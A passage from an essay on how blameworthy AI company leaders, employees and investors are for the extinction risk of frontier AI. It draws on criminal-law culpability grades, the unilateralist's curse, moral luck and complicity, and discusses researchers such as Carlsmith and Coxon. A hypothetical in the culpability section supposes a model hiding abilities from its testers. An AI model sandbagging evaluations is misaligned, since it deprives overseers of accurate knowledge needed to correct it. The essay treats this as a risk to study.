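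In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is the statement in the essay that fits the argument worst. A builder who relies on the argument already holds that a pause is infeasible, but will find it much harder to say that a pause would be undesirable even if everyone joined. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A pause that also bound those states would address the first reason. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want such a pause. If he wouldn't, he isn't building only because others will, and he has to defend the risk by AI's benefits and by his confidence that he can control it.

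## How blame depends on what the builder believes

A builder who can't justify the risk does wrong, but how much we should blame them depends largely on what they believed. Imagine four people who run identical AI companies. They run the same safety tests and launch the same system on the same day. Anna wants it to replace humanity. Ben doesn't, but he is nearly certain that it will kill everyone. Clara puts the chance of that at 10%. David has never looked into the risk.

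### Four developers who do the same thing

Criminal law has a well-developed way of sorting such cases. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to copy, defines four grades of fault in its section 2.02. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its rules on fault. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists the grades from most to least culpable. When the offence involves a result, such as a death, they are roughly these:

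- A person acts purposely if causing the result is their conscious object.
- A person acts knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.
- A person acts recklessly if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- A person acts negligently if they should be aware of such a risk, and their failure to notice it departs grossly from the care a reasonable person would take.

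Anna acts purposely if she wants people to die, even if she thinks the chance is only 2%. If she hopes for a gentle succession in which people choose to have fewer children, she isn't aiming at anyone's death. Ben acts knowingly, which requires him to be "practically certain" of the result. Someone who put p at 50% would fall well short of that, so most of the worried insiders are at worst in Clara's position. Clara is reckless if the risk she takes is unjustifiable. David is negligent if a reasonable person running his company would have looked into the danger.

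The gap between Ben and Clara may be smaller than the list suggests. The Code's article on homicide, which Open Casebook reproduces, classes a killing as murder if it is purposeful, knowing, or reckless in a way that shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. Russian roulette is the textbook example of the reckless kind. In 1946, before the Code existed, Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a teenager's murder conviction for shooting a friend in a version of the game, although he had meant no harm.

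The Code doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as "substantial", and no single number would work. A surgeon may take a 10% risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but nobody may take a 1% risk of killing a stranger for fun. With everyone's life at stake, 1% is surely substantial, so Clara's guilt depends mainly on whether she has a justification.

### What a belief in one's own good influence excuses

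Suppose Clara thinks the risk would be 12% without her company, because a more careless rival would take its place. On her estimate, d is −2 percentage points. If she is right and has good grounds for thinking so, the risk she takes is justifiable and she isn't reckless, even though she believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die.

If she has good grounds but is wrong, she makes everyone less safe, but it would be hard to blame her much. Her excuse is much weaker if she is sincere but has poor grounds, perhaps because the idea flatters her and she has never asked anyone who disagrees. The Code defines a reasonable belief as one that a person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding. We can apply that test to her belief about d by asking whether she ignored obvious reasons to doubt it.

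This makes Clara's estimate of d more important than her estimate of p. But d is harder for outsiders to check, and her salary, shares and self-respect all depend on it being negative.

### Not knowing and not wanting to know

David might say that he can't be responsible for a danger he never thought about. Trusilo and Danks (2024) reject this kind of excuse in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, because blame depends on what you could reasonably have foreseen. They imagine a machine that kills a random person if you happen to take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you don't know about the machine, you aren't to blame for the death, because you couldn't have foreseen it. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

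They were writing about civilian AI that armies might use, but the principle applies just as well to catastrophe. David could easily have learned of the risk, because several heads of AI companies have warned of it in public. LeCun, by contrast, knows the arguments and rejects them.

"Culpable Ignorance" (1983), by the philosopher Holly Smith, describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known better if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. When he treats the baby he is doing his best with what he knows, so if he is to blame, it must be for the earlier decision not to read the journal. David is likewise at fault for his earlier decisions, and more so with each warning he ignores.

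Wilful ignorance is worse. Suppose an engineer tells David that the model may be hiding abilities from its testers and proposes a test, but David cancels it because a bad result would delay the launch. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't exist. If David thought it 90% likely that the model was hiding abilities, the law could treat him as if he knew. At 10%, this rule wouldn't cover him, but he could still be reckless because he was aware of a risk.

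The exception for builders who actually believe their AI is safe covers honest optimists, but also people who talk themselves into optimism. A cancelled test can help tell them apart. Developers may skip a test for innocent reasons, such as its cost, but someone who was sure the model was safe would have little reason to fear the result.

### The penalty on candour

Clara, who builds AI, tells the public that there is a 10% chance it will disempower humanity. Her rival Edward calls the idea science fiction. If Edward believes this after a careless look at the evidence, he is merely negligent, while Clara may be reckless. That would make her more blameworthy than Edward, even though she studied the danger more carefully and told people the truth about it.

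Clara's awareness of the risk is a good reason to judge her more harshly. If a man fires a gun towards your house because he carelessly assumes it isn't loaded, you have a serious complaint. You have a stronger one if he knows there is a one in ten chance that it is loaded, because he considered the risk to your life and took it anyway. Telling you the odds beforehand does little to excuse him. A smoker can respond to the warning on a cigarette packet by quitting, but the farmer in Bangladesh can do nothing with Clara's estimate.

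Clara is reckless because of her belief, though, not because she admits it. If Edward privately puts p at 10% too, he is just as reckless, and he is also lying to the people he endangers. The public can't see what he thinks, so it will probably blame Clara more, which gives every developer a reason to imitate Edward. Their lawyers would tell them to stop estimating p, or not to run tests that might produce embarrassing documents. The public would then lose the testimony of people like Hubinger and Carlsmith, which is some of the best evidence it has about what happens inside the companies.

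Excusing everyone who confesses would be no better, since developers could then endanger people without blame as long as they admitted it publicly. Aviation has a more sensible compromise. American pilots who report their own accidental rule-breaking to a NASA scheme within ten days generally escape a fine or suspension, but deliberate violations aren't protected. AI developers could similarly get some protection for reporting accidents and alarming test results, but not for deciding to build the AI in the first place.

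We can also reduce the penalty for candour by expecting more of people who deny the danger. If the evidence available to Edward would lead a reasonable person to put p at 10%, he should have to explain why he doesn't. His ignorance would then give him less of an advantage over Clara.

### Why a builder should distrust the decision to build

Clara's best defence depends on her own estimate of d, and the unilateralist's curse gives her reason to distrust that estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares people in her position with bidders at an auction. The bidder with the highest estimate of the object's value wins, and so has often paid too much.

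In one model, a harmful project has a true value of −1. Each person who could launch it makes their own estimate of its value, with a standard error of 1, and launches it if that estimate is above zero. The chance that someone launches it rises from 16% with one person to about 50% with four and 82% with ten.

In the model, the project goes ahead even though nobody is selfish or biased, because any one person can launch it. The person who does is likely to be whoever most underestimates the harm. Among ten people, the most optimistic person's estimate is on average about 1.5 above the truth, so a project worth −1 would seem to that person to be worth about +0.5.

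Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two, saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Sensible bidders protect themselves by bidding less than they think the object is worth. Similarly, people in the model do best if they ask what the project is probably worth, assuming everyone else has decided against it. If good and bad projects are equally common, and their values vary about as much as people's errors, each person should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

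Suppose that four founders could each start an AI company, that their estimates of d have a standard error of 2 percentage points of risk, and that the true values of d vary around zero by about the same amount. Each founder should go ahead only if they estimate that the company would lower the risk by at least 2 points. If Clara estimates a reduction of 1 point, she should stay out.

Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that the project is equally good or bad whoever launches it, but Clara's whole case is that she would do it better than others. The AI industry also differs from the model because people's estimates aren't independent. People in AI read the same arguments and move between the same companies. If they all make the same mistake, Clara learns less from other people's reluctance or agreement.

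She also has little reason to take comfort from several other companies' decisions to build, because people who thought it too dangerous never acquired the means to do it, or gave them up. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem when they discuss a vote among everyone able to launch a project. Such a vote would favour going ahead, because the opponents would already have dropped out, and it might be fairer to include everyone the project would affect.

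A more general objection is that progress often depends on mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support a rule against acting alone, but they suggest that we may remember the mavericks who were right more readily than the ones who were wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites their admission in support of the objection.

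*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a better answer. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on, even if he is too optimistic about it, because years of trials will expose the problem. More generally, optimists do less harm where later stages catch their mistakes. Armstrong thinks the curse is most dangerous for rare disasters, thinly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. Ten years later, developers still don't need a regulator's approval to launch a frontier model in the United States or the European Union, so Clara has more reason to doubt herself than the chemist does.

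To satisfy this duty, Clara should do more than feel humble. She should ask people who declined to build what worried them, go ahead only if the balance favours it by a wide margin, and have someone who owns no shares in the company check her estimate of d. She can also accept a group's decision without changing her mind, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". If she does none of this, her belief that she makes the world safer is negligent, even if it is sincere, and no longer excuses her.

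### If everything goes well

Suppose Clara launches without a good justification, nobody dies, and ten years later her system has cured most cancers. Many people would think she had been right to launch.

In the 1970s, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel showed how deeply our judgements about luck and blame conflict. Williams called the problem moral luck, and expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), it conflicts with the principle that we can judge people only for what they control. Yet most of us do blame people for their bad luck. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* retells Nagel's case of two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. We tend to blame that driver more.

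Nagel pointed out that luck affects the situations people face, their characters and the causes that made them who they are, as well as the results of what they do. Most of us will never have the chance to run an AI company, and some of us would do what Clara does if we had it. Nagel feared that if we subtracted everything due to luck, nothing would be left to blame. We can compare two outcomes of the same decision without solving that problem, because Clara has the same character and opportunities in both.

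The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes being responsible for more things from being more blameworthy. If the launch kills everyone, Clara is responsible for 8 billion deaths. If it doesn't, she is responsible only for having risked them. But she made the same choice on the same evidence, so she is equally blameworthy in both cases. This seems right, and it fits the Code, which sets the same punishment for some attempted crimes as for completed ones, although American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder.

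The risk of extinction is another reason not to base blame on the outcome. If p really is 10%, about nine in ten such launches will end without a catastrophe, and anyone who waited for the outcome before assigning blame would acquit the developers responsible for them. If a launch did cause extinction, nobody would be left to blame its developer.

In Williams's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a fictionalised Gauguin leaves his family to paint in Tahiti, not knowing whether he will be a great painter. Williams thinks we will judge Gauguin differently depending on whether he succeeds, but not that success would necessarily let him justify himself to the family he left. Likewise, if Clara cured her patients, they would have every reason to be glad, and some might forgive her, but that wouldn't show that she had been entitled to gamble with their lives.

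### Holding builders to account beforehand

Courts usually make someone pay for harm after it happens. They can't do that after extinction, and the threat of liability may not deter a developer who expects to end up either very rich or dead, so any accountability for catastrophe has to come before it happens.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, proposes strict liability for frontier developers. They would have to pay for harm their systems cause even if nobody could prove carelessness, as people who use or store explosives often must. The Institute argues that victims can't be expected to prove a developer's safety decisions were negligent, because they can't see those decisions. An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that fear of lawsuits can push AI companies towards safer practices. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers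 going further, with criminal offences for developers whose AI agents endanger society as a whole, whatever the developers believed.

Strict liability no longer penalises Clara for candour, because her beliefs don't matter. But it treats careful and careless developers alike, which is harder to accept in a criminal case than in a civil claim for damages. And unless the law punishes creating the danger, strict liability still applies only after something has gone wrong.

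Under a proposal published in Noema, a developer whose system causes a small harm that reveals a much larger danger would pay for the larger danger as well. This is a sensible way to make developers worry about risks that no insurer could cover, but the sums quickly become absurd. If a court valued each life at $10 million, somewhat less than US regulators do, the lives of 8 billion people would be worth $80 quadrillion. A developer who had created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would owe $80 billion, which the largest companies could just about pay. At a p of 10%, Clara would owe $8 quadrillion, more than 60 times what the world economy produces in a year. A fine that large amounts to a ban, and refusing permission in advance would be simpler.

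The Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly endanger another person's life, even if nobody gets hurt. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, whose author says he isn't a lawyer, considers using such laws against AI developers. He thinks this would be difficult in the United States, because courts prefer to act against conduct that closely resembles something that has already killed people, such as firing a gun towards a crowd. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, and Clara's public estimate of it would be the best evidence.

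In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start with governments instead, arguing that the right to life in international law obliges states to regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely extinction is. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies, which removes the problem of moral luck. The duty also covers dangers that start in one country and threaten people in another, so in principle it protects the farmer in Bangladesh, but she has little hope of enforcing it because the United States doesn't allow individuals to bring complaints against it to the UN committee that monitors the right.

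Druzin and colleagues argue that people who design AI know they can't predict what it will do, so the system's complexity doesn't reduce their responsibility. Someone who goes ahead "notwithstanding the grave risk" should bear "heightened responsibility". This is close to the Code's idea of recklessness, and it rules out the excuse that nobody could have known exactly what would happen. Druzin and colleagues concede that the point may seem moot if a superintelligence ends humanity. Human rights law also binds states, not private companies. So they look to national law, under which states would license and supervise developers and prosecute those responsible for smaller attacks.

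They also think developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, since developers hold most of the relevant information. Such a rule would be very useful, but they admit that it lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read one into a treaty about river pollution.

Licensing looks like the most promising of these ideas, because it doesn't depend on a disaster or a near miss. It could also solve the problem of candour. Each applicant would have to submit its estimate of p and the evidence for it, and the regulator would punish false statements and concealed tests, not high estimates. Edward would gain nothing by staying silent, because neither he nor Clara would get a licence if the risk was too high.

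Regulators would then share the responsibility. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the typical respondent rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of the 24 risks, and rated governments and other regulators as about as responsible. The respondents were judging who has to act, not who would be to blame.

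### Whether this responsibility is new

If Clara has no justification, her fault is ordinary recklessness. Her responsibility might still differ in kind from a reckless driver's, because the possible harm is far larger and irreversible, everyone alive is exposed to it, and there would be no remedy.

The scale of the possible harm makes the builder's fault far more serious, but leaders who prepare for nuclear war also put hundreds of millions of lives at risk. Extinction is different because, beyond the additional deaths, everything that people would have gone on to do would be lost.

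Many harms are irreversible, including every killing and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Survivors can usually learn from an irreversible mistake and avoid repeating it, but extinction would leave no one to do so.

Exposing everyone to a risk isn't new either. Leaded petrol put lead into the blood of people all over the world, and atmospheric nuclear tests spread fallout just as widely, in both cases without people's consent. Exposing everyone therefore makes Clara's case more serious but not unique, though the danger to each person in those earlier cases was much smaller than 10%.

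The best candidate is the absence of any remedy. A murdered man can't be compensated, but his family can, and a court can convict his killer. After extinction, none of this would be possible. After permanent disempowerment, people might know who was responsible but be unable to do anything about it. An engineered plague that killed everyone would also leave no remedy, so this feature belongs to extreme risks in general, not only to AI.

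We let people take risks partly because they can be held to account later. A driver doesn't need her neighbours' approval for each journey, since if she hits one of them, the police will investigate and her insurer will pay. If Clara's AI disempowers humanity, nobody will be able to hold her to account, so she has to answer for the risk before she launches, to people who have the power to stop her. If she puts p at 10% and resists every such check, she is avoiding the only kind of accountability that could apply to her.

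## The responsibility of employees and other contributors

Clara runs her company, but thousands of other people build its system, using investors' money and other firms' chips. Suppose the company has 5,000 employees and adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, or 40 million expected deaths. Divided equally, that is a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths, per employee. Nobody could notice such a small change in *p*, and almost any employee could say, probably truthfully, that the company would carry on without them.

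### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government policy that it's hard to say who is responsible when it goes wrong. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, and to excuse those who couldn't have known better or had no real choice, rather than blame whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. Blaming whoever is in charge lets everyone else do as they're told with a clear conscience, and blaming the organisation doesn't show what any particular person should have done differently.

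An employee's contribution may seem to make no difference. Christopher Kutz addresses such cases in *Complicity* (2000), a book about responsibility for contributing to wrongs that other people carry out. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which involved more than a thousand planes. The firestorm was already burning when many of the crews arrived, so if any one crew had stayed home, it probably wouldn't have saved anybody. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the destruction, because each deliberately did his part in it.

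Parfit would ask which group of people could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Kutz asks what people meant to do together, which is easier to establish when a company announces its aims. On his account, a researcher who means to help build superintelligence shares responsibility for the danger even if her employer could replace her within a week.

An employee's intention doesn't settle how much she has to answer for, and it's unclear which employees count as complicit. The accountant who processes her salary, for example, may intend only to do the accounts. Complicity also requires the project to be wrong. If the company does lower the total risk, its staff aren't complicit in any wrongdoing.

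### How much each contributor has to answer for

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to grade complicity. They ask how bad the wrong is, and whether the contributor acted freely, knew what she was contributing to and shared the wrongdoers' purpose. They also ask how much her contribution mattered, which depends on whether the wrong could have happened without it, how directly it led to the wrong and whether she could undo it.

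Lepora and Goodin discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many of the killers controlled the camps and lived off the food that aid agencies brought for everyone. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other agencies stayed because the refugees needed them. Lepora and Goodin think a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to contribute, all things considered. So even a high grade of complicity doesn't prove that somebody should resign.

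If what Clara's company does isn't justified, "complicity" is too weak a word for her role, because she commits the wrong herself. She chose the plan, knows the risk and could delay the launch tomorrow.

A pretraining researcher works on the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Her discoveries make the model more capable, so they lead quite directly to the danger. She can't undo them by leaving, because the company keeps her methods. By one estimate, Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year in 2025. Companies don't usually pay that much for people they can easily replace, which counts against the excuse that anyone could do her job. If she has never thought about extinction, she has a partial excuse, though it gets weaker each year.

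A safety researcher at an AI company wants to prevent AI from disempowering humanity, which counts strongly in her favour. But she may contribute to that outcome. Methods that make a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell, and her presence reassures politicians and recruits that the company can be trusted. She can't plead ignorance if her work turns out to help the company more than the rest of us, because she understands the danger better than almost anyone.

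Investors' responsibility varies even more. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company, and a person with a pension fund may not know that they own any. Early investment matters far more. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has funded research on extinction risks for many years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, when the company had nothing to sell. He knew about the danger and his money was hard to replace, so by these factors he would bear a lot of responsibility if founding Anthropic was a mistake, and deserve some of the credit if it lowered the risk.

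### George's job offer

Bernard Williams told the best-known story about taking a job like this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will exist whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

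A utilitarian should tell George to take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he was also troubled by how quickly utilitarians reach it. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. A utilitarian would have him treat that conviction as one preference among many, and drop it as soon as somebody else's plans meant that dropping it would do more good. Williams called this an attack on his integrity. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, distinct from our responsibility for what we fail to stop others doing.

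An obvious objection is that George keeps his integrity at other people's expense. If the zealous chemist invents a nerve gas two years sooner, its victims may wonder why George's convictions mattered more than their lives. Williams's argument shows that "someone worse would do it" doesn't settle whether George should take the job, because he would also have to live as a person who makes weapons. It doesn't show that he must refuse in every case, and refusing would be odd if his slowness would certainly save a city.

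The story fits the pretraining researcher fairly well, if she thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet, but it fits the safety researcher badly. George could contribute to peace only by doing his job slowly, and he could hardly tell his employer so. The safety researcher can openly try to make the system safer, because the company hired her to do that. Her job is more like developing antidotes at George's laboratory, which many opponents of chemical weapons could agree to do without acting against their convictions.

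Many AI employees also object only to the timing of what they are building. Carlsmith thinks humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to fulfil anywhere near its potential. George was poor, whereas someone who turns down Anthropic can usually find another well-paid job. She can therefore refuse much more easily than he could, and has more reason to suspect her motives if she accepts.

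### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith started at Anthropic in mid-November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. He thinks everyone who works at Anthropic should directly face the chance that the company will help cause human extinction. He is helping to write the document that sets out Claude's character, which he considers an unprecedented technical and philosophical problem that suits his background. He had also written about AI development from a distance for years and wanted to see how it works from the inside.

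Carlsmith raises a good objection to his own job. It's easy to write a rule that tells an AI not to take over the world, but much harder to build an AI that obeys it. If most of the danger comes from AIs that ignore their instructions, better instructions won't help much. He has some sympathy with this objection but thinks the work is still worth trying.

He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He says that an employee by default strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But he thinks a person can rightly work for a harmful company if their own work counteracts the harm. At Clara's company, for example, each employee's equal share of the added risk is 8,000 expected deaths. A safety researcher there whose work removes 0.001 percentage points of risk would save 80,000 expected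 lives, ten times as many. Nobody can measure effects this small, so she has to rely on her own judgement of whether the work helps, which she forms while being paid by the company.

Carlsmith made some arrangements to protect his judgement. He needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, and may publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he can't write as much or as freely as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to keep talking to people with different views and to live so that he can afford to leave. If he concludes that the job was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave, though he thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

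One reader said that Carlsmith's essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of using convoluted reasoning to defend a job he knew was wrong. The reader thought Carlsmith should have worked for an international treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat. Another reader thought Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently.

Carlsmith published a detailed case against himself under his own name, whereas people who rationalise usually play that case down. But listing objections can also make a person feel that he has dealt with them. A better test is what would make him leave, and he is vaguer about that. His conditions mostly concern his own freedom and usefulness. He doesn't say how anyone would recognise when Anthropic should drop out of the race, or commit to resigning if the company carried on. The treaty objection is also hard to assess, because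 he keeps the details of his alternatives private. These gaps leave him a lot of room to stay, though they don't show that he chose wrongly.

### Why Coxon left

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He found the company's efforts sincere but concluded that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments step in or the industry slows down together. He resigned on 8 September, after four months at Anthropic.

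Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Rediff reports that he called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He also argued that anyone who joins the race hoping to solve alignment along the way needs extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, according to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Coxon thinks there is a better course. CTech reports that he believes incidents like the attack on Hugging Face have made agreements between American companies more achievable, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

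In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. But he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. His resignation therefore reflects his judgement that Anthropic was trying but that this wasn't enough, and it isn't evidence of misconduct at the company.

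Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. As he told Mills, he had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company of irresponsibility too, which is unlikely to raise its share price.

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, agreed and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Marks said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and because they fear competitors who are less responsible. He stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026). Amodei said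 he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). A company spokesperson said that Anthropic had always been open about the risks and built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry (KSL, *'Gambling with our lives'*).

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees Coxon and Hubinger as weighing the same reason to keep working, the fear of worse competitors, which Hubinger found good enough and Coxon did not. But when Coxon left, Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable, whereas if Hubinger left, it would lose someone who tries to make them safe. One person could therefore be right to leave and another right to stay, even if they agreed about every fact, including a *p* above 10%.

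Losing one pretraining researcher probably slowed Anthropic very little, so most of the effect of his departure had to come from the attention it got. His post had over 115 million views within a day. Fortune (2026) counts his departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement since 2023, and cites public support from serving staff as part of what made it different. If so, the people who stayed helped make his departure matter, because he would have been easier to dismiss if they had kept quiet.

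### What someone who stays owes everyone else

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. He later wrote eight principles for people in the race to build AI as capable as humans. He asks them to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for risky decisions, and not to impose serious risks without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. They should have a way out of the race, know accurately how far ahead their rivals are, compare the harm of losing with the harm of racing, and seriously try the alternatives. They shouldn't give power to anyone who can't be held to account, and they should notice when they can't live up to their own principles.

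The demand for overwhelming evidence is the hardest principle to apply. Saunders first suggested that benefits might have to be ten times as large as costs. When a reader objected that this would cripple even careful developers, he said he wanted something more like a 95% chance of doing good overall, after allowing for bias. That standard is reasonable for launching a superintelligence, but applied to taking a job, it would exclude a safety researcher who thought it 80% likely that she would make everyone safer, even though the effects of turning the job down could be just as irreversible as those of taking it. The other principles are more useful to her because they concern how she should behave once she has the job.

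An employee of an AI company should start by telling the public what she thinks. Outsiders treat her presence as a sign that the company is responsible. If she believes that it has no adequate plan, or that a well-coordinated world would stop it, her silence misleads the people whose lives are at risk. In 2025 two critics of the companies argued that safety researchers who would prefer an international ban on dangerous AI to the present race should say so openly. They thought politicians would never act while the experts inside the companies seemed content, and that people who keep their objections private more easily let them fade.

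A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought a ban was politically unlikely, and that public calls for one might lead senior managers to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He added that a large company would probably stop an employee from giving interviews if she kept making inflammatory remarks, and that this was normal corporate behaviour. One of his critics replied that a company that lets researchers discuss their work, but not say that the race is reckless, is using them to make itself look safe. In that case, the employee might do more good elsewhere.

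The DeepMind researcher's worry is serious, because losing influence would defeat the purpose of staying, but events have since weakened it. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees across the companies told the world to shut down every company, including their own. Well over a thousand signed the letter of July 2026, though its request was much milder. In September, Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon under their own names. Talking openly is evidently less risky than it was, at least at Anthropic.

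Employees can be candid without supporting a ban. A researcher at OpenAI who opposed one still wanted colleagues to feel free to call for it, and pressure to sign statements stronger than one's beliefs would produce another kind of dishonesty. An employee owes the public her own estimate of *p*, whether she thinks the company's plan is good enough, and whether she would support an enforced agreement to stop. She should also give specifics where she lawfully can. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most but gave no examples, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, so outsiders had very little to check.

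She also has to remain able to leave. Saunders discovered that OpenAI had agreements under which departing staff could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, and that it kept these terms secret from current staff. OpenAI withdrew the agreements after they became public. Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements too, and has stopped using and enforcing them. Someone who takes a job at a frontier developer should refuse any such clause and keep enough savings to live on for a year or two. Otherwise neither she nor her employer can take her threat to resign very seriously.

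Employees who own shares in their company have a conflict of interest. If a researcher owns $5 million of shares and recommends a delay that halves their value, she loses $2.5 million. A reader told Carlsmith that refusing shares was one of the most basic precautions for anyone who would help to judge whether an AI is safe. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real, but decided to take the shares for now because he wanted money to give away, as well as security and freedom for himself and his family. An Anthropic employee said that his own shares affected his thinking much less than his friends, his status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. He may be right, but people are poor judges of what influences them.

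Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and can even make it worse. According to the same discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of shares that its early employees donate, up to half of their holding. An employee who pledges $1 million of shares can therefore send $4 million to charity, and if the share price halved, causes she cares about would lose $2 million. Companies would do better to pay safety staff the same total in cash. Until they do, safety staff should sell what shares they can whenever they can. How strict they need to be depends on their power. An engineer with no say over launches can reasonably keep some shares, but someone who signs off safety tests shouldn't stand to gain or lose a fortune from the result.

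Finally, she should decide in advance what she will refuse to do. People in jobs like this are usually asked for a series of small concessions, such as a slightly earlier launch and then a slightly weaker test, rather than one outrageous thing, and at each step it seems sensible to stay and limit the damage. Saunders saw both the value and the limits of working from inside. An early draft of OpenAI's safety rules didn't say whether the company would release a model in its highest risk category. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release one without first reducing the danger. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and many or all of the people who had spoken up later left.

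Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has described his limit, speaking only for himself. He would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve. That is a fair question, but a company under pressure will nearly always be able to answer that a pause would achieve nothing. A limit is more useful if it refers to events that an employee can observe for herself. She might refuse to work on the next model if the company cancelled a test because it feared the result, broke a promise to let outsiders inspect the model, opposed an agreement that its main rivals had accepted, or forbade her to state her estimate of *p*. She should write the limit down before she starts and give a copy to someone outside the company who can remind her of it.

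If she reaches that point, she should refuse the work, explain why, and resign if the company insists. One refusal may change nothing, but employees can also make conditional promises to one another. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic said in 2025 that he would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt as he did. Researchers like him could sign a pledge to resign that took effect only when a fifth of the research staff at each leading company had signed it. They would not have to give up their jobs for a merely symbolic protest, since a company could not replace a fifth of its researchers in a week.

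## What earlier scientists did when they feared their own work

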